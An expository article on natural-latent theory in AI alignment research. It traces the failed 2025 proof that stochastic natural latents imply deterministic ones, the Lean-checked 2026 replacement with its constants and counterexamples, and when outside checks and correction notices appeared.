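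The example is consistent with Lorell's theorem. The total error is 0.5304 bits for Λ and 0.4690 bits for the copy, so the best deterministic latent is better than Λ. The example remains consistent with the theorem for every q and every probability of revealing X1, because the total for Λ is a weighted average of the totals for the constant and the copy, and so is never below the smaller of the two.

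A stochastic latent can mix the constant and the copy in any proportion, while a deterministic latent has to be one or the other. This difference matters when the mediation error must be exactly the same, because the constant exceeds that limit slightly and is excluded.

In this family, allowing the deterministic latent up to twice the error of Λ is enough to remove the problem. When Λ reveals X1 at most half the time, the constant qualifies because its mediation error is at most twice that of Λ. When Λ reveals X1 more often, the copy qualifies because its redundancy error is less than twice that of Λ.

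The Claude review also suggested a stronger conjecture that this example doesn't refute. It says that if the mediation error on both sides of the theorem is multiplied by a weight w, a single constant K works for every w. Lorell's theorem is the case w = 1. The theorem also gives a bound for any other weight, but with C multiplied by the larger of w and 1/w, so the bound weakens as w moves away from 1.

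A single K for every weight would give nearly what the contributor wanted. Suppose Λ has mediation error m and total redundancy error r, both positive, and set w = r/m. The weighted stochastic total is then 2r, so some deterministic Γ satisfies

(r/m) I(X1;X2|Γ) + H(Γ|X1) + H(Γ|X2) ≤ 2Kr.

No term on the left can be negative, so the total redundancy error of Γ is at most 2Kr and its mediation error is at most 2Km. Each kind of error would be within a fixed factor of its stochastic counterpart, with no trading between redundancy and mediation error, but Lorell's proof does not establish this.

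### More than two observables

The GitHub user satchlj also published a Lean proof for any number of observables, written mainly with OpenAI's GPT 5.6. The bound again compares sums of errors, but it depends on the number of observables.

The first version of the proof used weak redundancy (any single observable can be discarded) instead of the strong redundancy its author had intended (any single observable is enough). The author noticed this only after reading and approving the statements and definitions. The two conditions are equivalent for two observables, so the mistake could not have shown up in the original theorem.

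Lean could not have caught this difference between the formal theorem and the intended one, because the proof of the weak version was correct. The author soon extended the files to cover both conditions and everything between them, so they now include a bound for each number of observables one might discard. The independent formalisation of the two-observable theorem is valuable because even an author who has read the definitions can overlook such a difference.

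Extending the two-observable work was not routine. In its review of the proof of 698, Claude had warned that the proof's methods were specific to two variables and might take effort to extend.

### A proof that explains little

Lorell declined to write the proof out in prose, joking that it was "not suitable for even impolite human company". He had not studied its internals closely either, and said that not having to do so was both a drawback and a selling point of formalising it. He could not say why the problem had been so difficult. The reader who asked him had suggested that the field might lack some intermediate theory in which the proof would be short, or that the conjecture might not be a natural one.

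The new proof is correct, but it gives no description of the deterministic latent comparable to the one in the failed proof. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, which presented the failed proof in August 2025, promised "qualitative new insights about natural latents", chiefly the merging of overlapping values.

The proof also provides no practical way to find that latent. In principle one can try every function of the observables and keep the best, but the number of functions grows too quickly with the size of the joint table. Each function divides the table's cells into groups, and there are 21,147 ways to do this for a table with three rows and three columns, and about 10 billion for one with four rows and four columns. Lorell therefore hoped for a constructive proof, which would show how to build Γ.

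Lowering the constant is partly a way to understand why the theorem holds. One commenter asked whether 500 would be any more useful than 1771, or whether only a single-digit constant would matter. The reply was that a nearly tight bound should reveal much more about the structure of the problem. If the true constant is about 2, a proof of 500 probably relies on steps that are far from tight and so explains little about why the theorem holds. The reader who had failed to get a proof from Claude Fable promised to spend as long as necessary understanding a proof with a small constant, if someone found one.

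According to Claude's review, the methods behind the bound of 698 include the maximal correlation of X1 and X2, which is the highest correlation that any function of X1 can have with any function of X2. For finite observables, it equals 1 exactly when the joint table splits into separate blocks, because the block label is then a function of each variable. For two fair bits that disagree with probability q, it is 1 − 2q, or 0.8 in the counterexample above. Maximal correlation therefore measures how close a table is to having blocks even when every cell is positive, and a more readable proof might start from it.

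## Who checked each result before later work relied on it?

The five results that Wentworth and Lorell published between 2023 and August 2025 have no public record of an outside check before later work used them. Readers found the two mistakes afterwards, one within about six months and the other within two months. Anyone who builds on the 2026 proof, however, can have Lean check Lorell's files again.

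Someone may have checked a result even if there is no public record of it, because people often read a proof closely, find nothing wrong and post nothing. Gillen and Harwood might not have posted anything about the resampling proof if they had found neither an error nor a better constant.

| Result | Announced | Known outside checks | First relied on by | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagram rules | Wentworth and Lorell, 16 November 2023 | Oli built a proof with them, by May 2024; Kosoy reviewed the post, late 2024; Lorxus re-derived one rule | Fundamental theorem, December 2023 | One rule was wrong and has a replacement; the others stand |
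| Fundamental theorem | Wentworth and Lorell, December 2023 | Readers questioned single steps; Ebtekar re-derived it, late 2025 | Uniqueness results in the same post | Proved |
| Deterministic form | Wentworth and Lorell, July 2024 | Ebtekar re-derived it, late 2025 | September 2025 paper at the latest | Proved |
| Resampling theorem | Wentworth and Lorell, 21 August 2025 | Gillen and Harwood went through it line by line and tested it numerically, by October 2025 | Conversion proof, one day later | False |
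| 2025 conversion proof | Wentworth and Lorell, 22 August 2025 | Gillen and Harwood, in the same study | Claim that the new paper lost no generality, 4 September 2025 | Failed |
| 2026 conversion proof | Lorell, 11 August 2026 | A reader derived an independently written formal statement from it and ran Comparator | Proofs of smaller constants, August 2026 | Proved in Lean |

### Reviews and re-derivations of the early results

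Wentworth and Lorell wrote *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* to prepare for the fundamental theorem, and its worked example already used the diagram rules to prove that theorem. The closest outside check on record came from a reader they thank as Oli, whose own proof exposed the faulty reordering rule. The correction came almost five months after the fundamental theorem was made public.

In late 2024 Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, reviewed the same post for LessWrong's annual Review, in which users reassess and vote on posts from the previous year. She found the subject natural and interesting and some of the rules "quite non-obvious". She did not mention checking the proofs, and the correction to the reordering rule was already in place. She asked whether someone could classify all the cases in which one set of diagrams implies another diagram, and whether the rules follow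 from axioms in category theory, a general mathematical language for structures and the maps between them. She later suggested making the first question precise by asking how hard it is for a computer to decide whether a diagram follows from a given set.

A commenter called Lorxus worked on the second question in the summer of 2024 and derived the joint independence rule. Under this rule, if each of several variables is nearly independent of the others taken together, the whole set is nearly independent, with an error no larger than the sum of the individual errors. Lorxus doubted that the Frankenstein and stitching rules would follow in the same way. This re-derivation supports one of the simplest rules but not the more powerful ones.

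The post that announced the fundamental theorem went through the same Review. One reviewer praised it as a classic. Another gave it a vote of 4 instead of 9 because the idea had been pleasant to think with but had not yet been very useful. Both reviewers were judging the post's value, so a high vote would not have been evidence that the proof was correct.

Some readers tested parts of the work. One doubted the step that adds an arrow from Λ to Λ' because the arrow seemed unjustified. This reader tried to combine the diagrams without it, which would have led to a conclusion that looked much too strong, but found no way to do so. Another asked for the proof of a side claim, that a natural latent in standard form is always approximately a deterministic function of the observables. This reader was told that the authors had largely stopped using the standard form and to ignore it. If "approximately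 deterministic" means low conditional entropy, the claim is false, because the standard form can keep noise such as a slightly correlated coin flip. The fundamental theorem does not use this claim.

Aram Ebtekar provided much better evidence in *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, where he proved both forms of the core theorem without diagrams. Wentworth and Lorell's assumptions imply his, and his conclusions are equivalent to theirs, so their theorems follow from his even if one distrusts every diagram rule. He was responding to the September 2025 paper, and Harwood and Gillen were already using his way of writing the conditions on 8 January 2026, so he did the check between those dates. By then the stochastic form was about two years old and the deterministic form more than a year old.

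### Two weeks in 2025

The resampling theorem appeared on 21 August 2025, and the conversion proof that needed it followed on 22 August. Wentworth and Lorell posted their rewritten paper on 4 September, though its PDF is dated 5 September. People outside the partnership had little time to examine the argument before Wentworth and Lorell used it.

An early copy of *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* preserves the discussion as it stood about a month later. It contains one comment, in which Jeremy Gillen doubted the scaling step, and one reply from Wentworth. Gillen later reported the flaw.

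The step Gillen doubted was correct, but it was close to the mistake, which was relying on the second-order approximation after that kind of scaling. Neither he nor Wentworth mentioned that mistake in the exchange.

The comments under *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* were mostly congratulations. One reader had worried that the research was stuck and took the theorem as a sign of progress. Another posted a summary written for a friend and warned that it was based only on the recap. A third suggested how to extend the idea to many observables.

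Only one commenter described testing part of the proof. This reader disliked the section on Pareto-optimal latents and tried to replace it with several simple transformations, none of which worked. The experiments concerned the half of the proof that has the gap in its weights, but they were unlikely to reveal the gap because the reader was looking for a shortcut.

LessWrong votes were no better a guide to whether a proof was correct. The conversion post had 126 points shortly before Gillen reported the flaw. In August 2026, ten months after the proof failed, it had 127 points, and the post announcing the machine-checked replacement had 100.

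Gillen and Harwood were confident of every step after checking the proof line by line, and found the error only through a numerical search. Without that search, a false theorem would have had a documented check by two careful readers.

Lorell's replacement theorem of 31 October 2025 uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence. A reader gave it a lighter test of the same kind, asking the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for code to check it on examples. The code found no counterexample, but the reader had not read the code and advised others to produce their own. Ordinary searches had also failed to show how badly the original resampling theorem was wrong, so this result adds little evidence beyond the written proof.

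### What the September paper needed

In the introduction to the forum version of their paper, Wentworth and Lorell explained why they were now willing to use deterministic latents throughout. They said they had just proved that a stochastic natural latent always comes with a deterministic one, so they could do this "without sacrificing generality". The paper depended on that proof for its claim of generality, and the proof failed.

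The theorems do not depend on it. Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem, Mediator Determines Redund, does not require a stochastic latent or resampling from one observable. Under their second theorem, Guaranteed Translatability, Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's exactly when hers is a natural latent. This follows from the first theorem and the fact that Bob may use X1 or X2 itself as his latent.

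In the abstract, Wentworth and Lorell claim that the natural latent conditions are the most general ones that guarantee translation, absent further constraints. The second theorem proves this for translation by a function, and that result was never in doubt. Only a separate claim, easily confused with the first, depended on the conversion theorem. It holds that requiring a function, instead of the looser stochastic relation in their earlier work, loses no generality.

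In one of the paper's informal examples, Wentworth and Lorell divide 1,000 rolls of a biased die into two halves and call the bias a natural latent between them. This is reasonable under the stochastic definition if a redundancy error of about 2.5 bits is acceptable (half a bit for each of the five free parameters of a six-sided die). But it fails under the paper's own definition, because 500 rolls leave the later digits of the bias unknown, and a continuous quantity with unknown digits has infinite entropy. The example needs a rounded version of the bias. The conversion theorem was supposed to guarantee that a good enough version exists whenever the original errors are small.

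From mid-October 2025 until August 2026, the claim that deterministic latents lose no generality had no proof in the approximate case. It now has one, but with a larger error bound. Suppose Alice has a stochastic natural latent whose three errors are each at most 0.001 bits, and Bob's latent mediates exactly. According to the 2025 proof, Alice could have switched to a deterministic latent with redundancy errors of 0 and 0.009 bits. The core theorem adds these errors, so Bob's latent would have determined hers to within 0.009 bits. With the 2026 theorem and a constant of 96, the total deterministic error is at most 96 × 0.003 = 0.288 bits, so Bob's latent determines hers to within 0.288 bits.

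### The ILIAD paper

The September paper replaced one that Wentworth and Lorell had written about a year before for the proceedings of ILIAD, a conference on the theory of AI alignment. In a surviving draft from 17 March 2025, they used stochastic latents and called the core theorem "Mediator Bottlenecks Redund".

| | ILIAD draft, March 2025 | Rewritten paper, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Any one observable can be dropped | Each observable determines the latent |
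| Link between Alice's and Bob's latents | Independent given X | No condition |
| What Alice must do | Resample her latent, unless X nearly determines it | Nothing further |
| Her guarantee | Her latent is a stochastic function of Bob's | Her latent is a function of Bob's |

The draft also relied on a harmless conversion claim. To describe when exact natural latents exist, Wentworth and Lorell let f1(x1) be the distribution of Λ given X1 = x1, and defined f2 in the same way for X2. Exact redundancy makes f1(X1) and f2(X2) equal with probability 1, so each observable determines their common value, which they proposed as a new natural latent. They still needed to show that this value mediates, but wrote that they "won't prove it here". The claim is true. Two cells in the same block of the joint table give the same distribution over Λ, and cells in different blocks give different ones, so the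 common value is equivalent to the block label. Their argument therefore already included the easy exact case before they had any proof of the approximate one.

Wentworth and Lorell do not mention any review of the ILIAD paper in their account of its history, but conference organisers may well have had referees read it. Its authors called it mediocre, and in August 2025 they declined to link to it because a better version was on the way. Its main theorem is still correct, since Ebtekar's proof of the stochastic form covers it.

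### When the correction notices appeared

Wentworth and Lorell discussed the failure openly from the day they looked into it, but the affected posts were corrected at very different times. Copies stored on GreaterWrong, a mirror of LessWrong, narrow down the dates.

| Place | Correction | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Comments under the resampling post | Gillen's report and the authors' updates | From mid-October 2025 |
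| Lorell's Jensen-Shannon post | Acknowledgement of the error | 31 October 2025 |
| Introduction to the forum version of the paper | Update saying that the proof failed | After mid-October 2025, almost certainly before 11 August 2026 |
| Top of the conversion post | Notice with a link to the new proof | Between 29 June and 16 August 2026 |
| Top of the resampling post | None | Still absent on 19 August 2026 |

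The conversion post had the longest delay with a known end. The copy of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* from 29 June 2026 has no notice, more than eight months after Gillen's report. The mirror might have been slow to update, but this copy links to Harwood and Gillen's post of 8 January 2026, so the notice was missing for nearly three months at least. No comment in the copy mentions the flaw. A visitor's only clue was the January post's title, *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, in the list of later posts that link to the proof.

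By 16 August 2026, the same post opened with a notice that one step "turned out to be invalid and we couldn't repair it". The next sentence links to the new proof, so Wentworth or Lorell must have written that sentence on or after 11 August. They may have added the whole notice then, or written the first sentence up to six weeks earlier.

The resampling post is in a worse state, because its theorem is false and has no replacement under the KL divergence. The copies of *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* from 11 June and 19 August 2026 have no notice at the top, and the main text still presents the theorem as proved, with the factor of nine. The refutation is easy to find in the comments, but readers who copy the bound without reading them will miss it. It is unknown whether a notice has been added since August.

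The forum version of the paper puts the update directly after the claim it corrects. Wentworth and Lorell wrote, "Nope, that proof turned out to have a fatal flaw", and added that the problem was still open. That was accurate until 11 August 2026, but a copy from 23 November still has the same wording, so the correction itself is now out of date. No revised version of the PDF is known, and this issue does not require changes to its theorems.

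The authors had handled the 2023 reordering rule better. They marked it as wrong in the list where it appears, so anyone who reads the rule there also sees the correction. They also thanked the reader, linked to the discussion and explained which case was still valid. In October 2024 they added a pointer to the new bookkeeping rule at the start of the same section.

### Who else used the failed proof

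No work by anyone else is known to have relied on the 2025 conversion proof before its error was found. In August 2026, the list under the conversion post showed five posts that link to it. Two are bounty announcements from April and May 2025, which predate the proof, so their links must have been added later. Two others are the September paper and the announcement of the 2026 proof. Only the January post by Harwood and Gillen comes from other people, and they cited the proof to explain what had gone wrong with it. Such lists cover only links between forum posts, so they would miss a citation in a journal article, a talk or unpublished work.

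The outside researchers closest to the problem treated it as open. In November 2025, Harwood wrote in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* that he and Gillen were still trying to prove the conversion theorem. A March 2026 post on *Condensation* and its relation to natural latents links to *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, whose theorem was never in question. The post is not listed among the pages that link to the failed proof.

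The damage was therefore mostly to the authors' own plans to drop stochastic latents and to compute deterministic constraints for triples of variables that pass the stochastic test. Both plans relied on a small constant. With a constant of 96, the 2026 theorem supports them only where the errors are very small.

Outside work on the 2026 proof began within weeks. This time, a reader had written down the formal statement before Lorell announced anything, so there was already a statement to check the proof against when it became public. The contributors who lowered the constant worked in copies of Lorell's project, where Lean rechecks the files they import. If one of those files had contained an invalid step of the kind Gillen and Harwood found in 2025, the contributors' proofs would not have compiled.
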